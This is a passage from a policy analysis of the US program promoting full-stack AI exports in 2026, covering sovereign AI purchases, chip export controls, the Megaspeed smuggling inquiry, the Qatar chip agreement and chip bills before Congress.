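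Confidential computing does not address a buyer's fear of losing access altogether. CNAS reported in April that governments worried about "kill switches" in American technology, and suggested these fears might be overblown. Two months later the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It restored access 18 days later, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe.

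Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the embargo's damage to that caused in 2013 when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. Kerry, who was acting Commerce Secretary then, recalls that foreign customers quickly began looking for alternatives to American technology. Distrust lasted for years, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Kerry counts some 46 countries that were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects by 2026.

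The cutoff also exposed a weakness in the full-stack idea, since losing one layer can disable the whole package. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) cites an industry source who said companies now had to plan for a layer becoming unavailable. The White House defended its policy as a balance.

Actual purchases suggest that governments want American technology but prefer to choose it piece by piece. India's government chose American hardware but an Indian model. In April 2025 it picked Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, to build a national language model and gave it access to thousands of Nvidia chips. Singapore's national AI program used models from Meta and Google for earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model, but built the version it released in November 2025 on Alibaba's Qwen. Language was a good reason to consider Qwen, since CNAS found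 that Chinese open-weight models outperform American ones in a wide variety of languages, including some with relatively few speakers.

Many private users are making the same choice as Singapore. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. A health ministry might choose differently from these developers, but the trend makes it hard to believe that demand for American models is strong regardless of price.

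Honduras did buy something close to an American package. MeetKai, a California company, supplied the country's sovereign AI platform through Hondutel, the state telecom company, which gave MeetKai local standing it could not have acquired alone. CNAS recommends this arrangement as a model for consortia. The sale also supports Winter-Levy and Tawil's point, because a fairly small American company reached a small, poor country without designation. The platform launched in November 2025, five months before Commerce accepted its first application.

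Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, equal to about two-fifths of the country's peak electricity demand. The project has reportedly stalled. It was too large for Kenya, and a federal introduction or a faster export license would not have changed that. IFP cites it as a reason to build for existing demand.

### Washington's answers

American officials have tried to redefine sovereignty as something countries can achieve by buying American products. At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and the head of the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI in favor of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration says this means "owning and using best in class technology". Kratsios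 also offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy through partnership. CNAS called the redefinition clever but inadequate, because governments would rather decide for themselves what sovereignty means.

The National Champion exception is a more practical answer. It could let Sarvam supply the model in an American package for India, which is close to what India chose on its own. But a government cannot count on getting an exception when it plans a purchase.

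In August 2026 the State Department announced a project to speed up trade in AI goods with the countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. According to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), the department hopes to commit up to $50 million to a digital system that verifies where chips, minerals and other goods come from, so that they clear customs faster. Panama's ports and customs agencies will test it first. Faster clearance helps a country that has already decided to buy, but the project does not pay for packages or give buyers more control over them.

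None of these offers limits Washington's power to cut off a customer. Open-weight models do the most to ease buyers' fear of being cut off, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. CNAS therefore wants the program to test American open-weight models for dangerous capabilities, then promote them to countries willing to accept somewhat weaker performance in exchange for control. CNAS also notes that Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a retreat from open-weight models, so buyers cannot assume Chinese ones will remain available.

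Chips are harder, because a country that wants to own them may need an American license. In November 2026 Commerce extended its licensing requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted US-based companies that meet reporting rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Brazilian or Indonesian ministry will therefore often find it easier to rent computing power from an American cloud company than to buy chips. Yet both countries are among the contested markets where IFP wants the program to concentrate.

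## Whether promoting exports weakens controls on AI chips

On November 16, 2026, the day it designated the first 33 packages, the Commerce Department filed a rule that makes it harder to send AI chips to five countries, including Brazil and Indonesia. A week later it agreed to let Qatar import up to 300,000 advanced chips and, the same day, filed papers to restrict sales to a Singapore company it considered a serious diversion risk. These decisions can be consistent, since a government may sell freely to some customers and refuse others, but critics doubt that Commerce can reliably tell which customers are which.

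### How exported chips could help China

Chinese developers can gain access to chips sold abroad through resale or rental. A company in Singapore might declare that its servers are for a data center in Malaysia, then sell them to a buyer in China. Or a Chinese company might rent servers that stay in Malaysia. Its engineers could upload training data from Beijing, train a model on the servers and download it, leaving customs officers no shipment to China to inspect.

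At a hearing on December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, objected to both practices (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed Nvidia for selling the chips and the government for letting it. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong (2026) made a similar complaint in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They argued that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. A group of senators had written to Commerce in November about remote access and smuggling, citing estimates that China's best AI is six to nine months behind America's. If the lead is that short, even a modest amount of extra computing power could matter.

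Large data centers abroad raise a separate concern, which is that American developers may run short of chips if American companies install them in the Gulf. Biden's officials were worried enough about this to limit the share of chips that American cloud companies could install abroad. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agrees that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country, as Huang (2026) told the senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang*. How much an export affects American users depends on what is scarce. While Nvidia cannot make enough chips, sending one to Doha means that a company in Texas goes without it. But if the Texan company already has chips in storage because it is waiting for electricity, the export does not set it back.

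The program also offers priority in license reviews, which could lead officials to rush them. A licensing officer has to work out who owns the buyer, who will use the data center, and whether it needs so many chips. Tracing the owners can take a long time. Priority moves an application up the queue without changing the standard for approval, so it should do little harm if the office has enough staff, but officials might come to treat it as a deadline. Commerce made the first designations less than three weeks ago, so it is too early to compare its licensing decisions.

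### The Megaspeed investigation

Smuggling happens. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In March 2026, prosecutors accused three people of conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The defendants may yet defeat these charges. But Huang told Scott that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

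The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to press reports cited by Evertiq. Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials later inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the inquiry, which became a criminal investigation. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce discussed it publicly, which is unusual.

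A week after that statement, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive any item covered by US export rules. Commerce normally refuses such licenses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the rule, Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. Singapore's police had investigated suspected false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense, though they believed she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role.

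Press reports allege more than either government has. According to Moon's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (2026), Bloomberg linked the same executive to a network of Chinese companies with smuggled chips. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). That account relies mostly on unnamed officials, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. Nvidia said the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked" in 2025, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims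 Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). By December 1 prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

Huang resigned on November 12, after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him through a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, but has since returned to his post. Neither the American nor the Singaporean government has confirmed that he was targeted. At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged the relationship, denied giving her confidential information, and said he did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The personal scandal has drawn most of the attention, but it provides little evidence of where the chips went.

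Whatever prosecutors find, the Megaspeed case is a good reason to be careful about large sales to little-known data center companies in Southeast Asia. It is weaker evidence against the program, because Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before Commerce designated any packages, and Megaspeed was a foreign company running its own data centers.

### The case for selling under American control

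Supporters of exports reply that selling to vetted partners is safer than leaving the market to China. Huang told the senators that the United States is "best served" when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. US officials can require an American cloud company that runs a data center in Kuala Lumpur to check its customers, and can punish it if it doesn't. They would lack that power over a data center full of Huawei chips.

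Chips are harder to resell when an American company operates the data center. An operator that removed thousands of chips from a working data center would have less computing power to sell, and its parent company would probably notice. American operation gives less protection against renting computing power to Chinese customers, since the operator can earn as much from them as from anyone else.

The comparison with Huawei is the weak part of the reply. Huawei has few chips to export, so if America refuses a doubtful buyer, it loses a sale that Huawei may not win.

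Tracking could make sales to foreign owners safer. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia said on November 30 it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Either measure could help investigators notice a missing chip. But a chip's location would not reveal who was renting it, and buyers who already fear an American cutoff may not welcome the software.

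### One department with two jobs

The International Trade Administration designates packages, and the Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports. Each has its own under secretary, who reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An anchor member could have its package designated and still fail to get a license for the chips.

Commerce sees no contradiction between promoting AI exports and controlling them. It wants the world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The same announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the November rule. This is unusual for an agency announcing its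 own regulation, and the pressure for tighter controls may have come from outside Commerce.

After Lutnick decides that a package is in the national interest, his own department has to judge whether exporting its chips would endanger national security, and a refusal would embarrass him. The existing safeguard is that the State, Defense and Energy departments can also review license applications and appeal decisions they oppose.

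House Democrats have asked Lutnick for records on whether Commerce halted the Megaspeed inquiry, and Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged the department's handling of the company, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Lutnick has promised to attend a hearing on December 17, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't.

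Trump has made the policy less clear. On November 20, he said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," because China would take them all. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that he promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that build them and said he had not briefed his own officials. Taken literally, this would end much of the export program, but Commerce announced the Qatar agreement three days later.

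### The rule of November 19

The rule's remote-access requirement applies in every country. A company now needs a license to export advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. Under US export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks at the customer's ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. The rule treats customers from Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes the same way.

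According to Morrison Foerster, computing power counts as significant above 12 million TPP, the measure Biden's officials used for their caps. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or fewer of its newer ones. The limit covers a single data center or several linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centers without any of them needing a license. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run separate experiments or serve a finished model to users.

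The requirement also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Thailand starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company next year, its owner or operator will need a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. Commerce will decide applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online.

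Companies had widely assumed that such rentals were legal. The rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals, so some operators may also face questions about past business.

The five-country requirement is broader in one respect, because it applies no matter who will use the chips. It covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The exemption for American companies covers any recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. Commerce can add countries, and it has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

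### The same chips in two Malaysian data centers

Suppose a server maker wants to ship 5,000 H100s to Malaysia. It could send them to a Malaysian company's data center or to an American company's data center nearby. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Who will use the chips | Malaysian-owned data center | American-owned data center |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian banks and hospitals only | License needed | No license, if the exporter reports |
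| The same, plus a Chinese developer renting 500 chips | License needed | No license, if the exporter reports |
| The same, plus a Chinese developer renting 2,000 chips | License needed | License needed |

Five hundred H100s total 7.9 million TPP, below the remote-access limit, while two thousand total 31.6 million, well above it. American ownership does not lift the limit, because the exemption covers only the five-country requirement.

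The exemption probably steers buyers toward American cloud companies. A Malaysian bank that needs computing power by the spring can rent it from an American company whose chips are already on their way, while a local competitor waits for a license from Commerce. The rule is barely two weeks old, and the strength of the effect will depend on how quickly the bureau approves Malaysian applicants. Local companies can plan around licenses if they take a month and most applications succeed, but some may give up on buying chips if licenses take a year.

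Commerce says the requirement is meant to prevent diversion, and an American parent is easier to investigate and punish than a foreign company, so the commercial advantage may be a side effect. That advantage still suits the export program, which promotes American cloud services as well as chips. The program's priority in license reviews is little help to an American-run data center in Malaysia with no large Chinese customers, because such a data center needs no license, but it is more help to a consortium that wants to sell chips to a Malaysian owner.

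The rule hurts local companies that want to own their chips, and governments that want local companies to own them. If the United States is slow to grant licenses, the rule could also give Huawei a chance to sell chips in Malaysia, provided it has enough to spare.

### The Qatar agreement

On November 23 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies run there. Commerce put the value at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would be about $67,000 a chip, so the figure probably includes complete servers or is based on expensive future chips.

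This allowance is generous by the standards of the Biden rule, which would have let a country that had reached an agreement with Washington import 100,000 H100s, not counting imports by approved companies. QAI's share alone matches that number, and Nvidia's newer chips are much more powerful than H100s.

The agreement sets security requirements for physical and remote access to the chips and includes Know Your Customer rules, which require operators to establish who is using their computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. Commerce announced no inspection schedule and no penalties for a breach, so the safeguards are hard for outsiders to judge.

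Qatar is a useful test of the argument for vetted partners. Its government has a lot to lose from a breach, and American companies will run up to two-thirds of the chips. Inspectors can also watch a few very large data centers more easily than hundreds of small resellers. But Commerce has promised to authorize the exports up to the agreed limit, so a licensing officer with doubts about one shipment would be holding up a deal between two governments. This could put more pressure on the officer to approve the shipment than designation would.

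The agreement does not address the concerns of those who want the chips kept in America. It also puts the chips within range of Iranian strikes like those on Amazon's data centers in the Emirates.

Commerce has not presented the agreement as part of the export program, and its announcement mentions neither the program nor any designated package. The department can make such deals without the program or a designated package. A company with a designated package could still win some of the business in Qatar.

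### Selling chips to China itself

Amodei and Krishnan's dispute over whether to close the Chinese market completely is still unsettled. As of December 2026, Commerce allows sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, case by case. Nvidia has stopped selling H200s in China but earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, Faisal reported. Congress may soon take part of the decision away from Commerce. The AI Overwatch Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan. On December 3, Scott endorsed adding both bills and the Chip Security Act to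 the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Warren supports all three. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for leaving them out because he thinks they would harm the American chip industry. Congressional leaders had agreed to include the measures but had not released the final bill by December 4.
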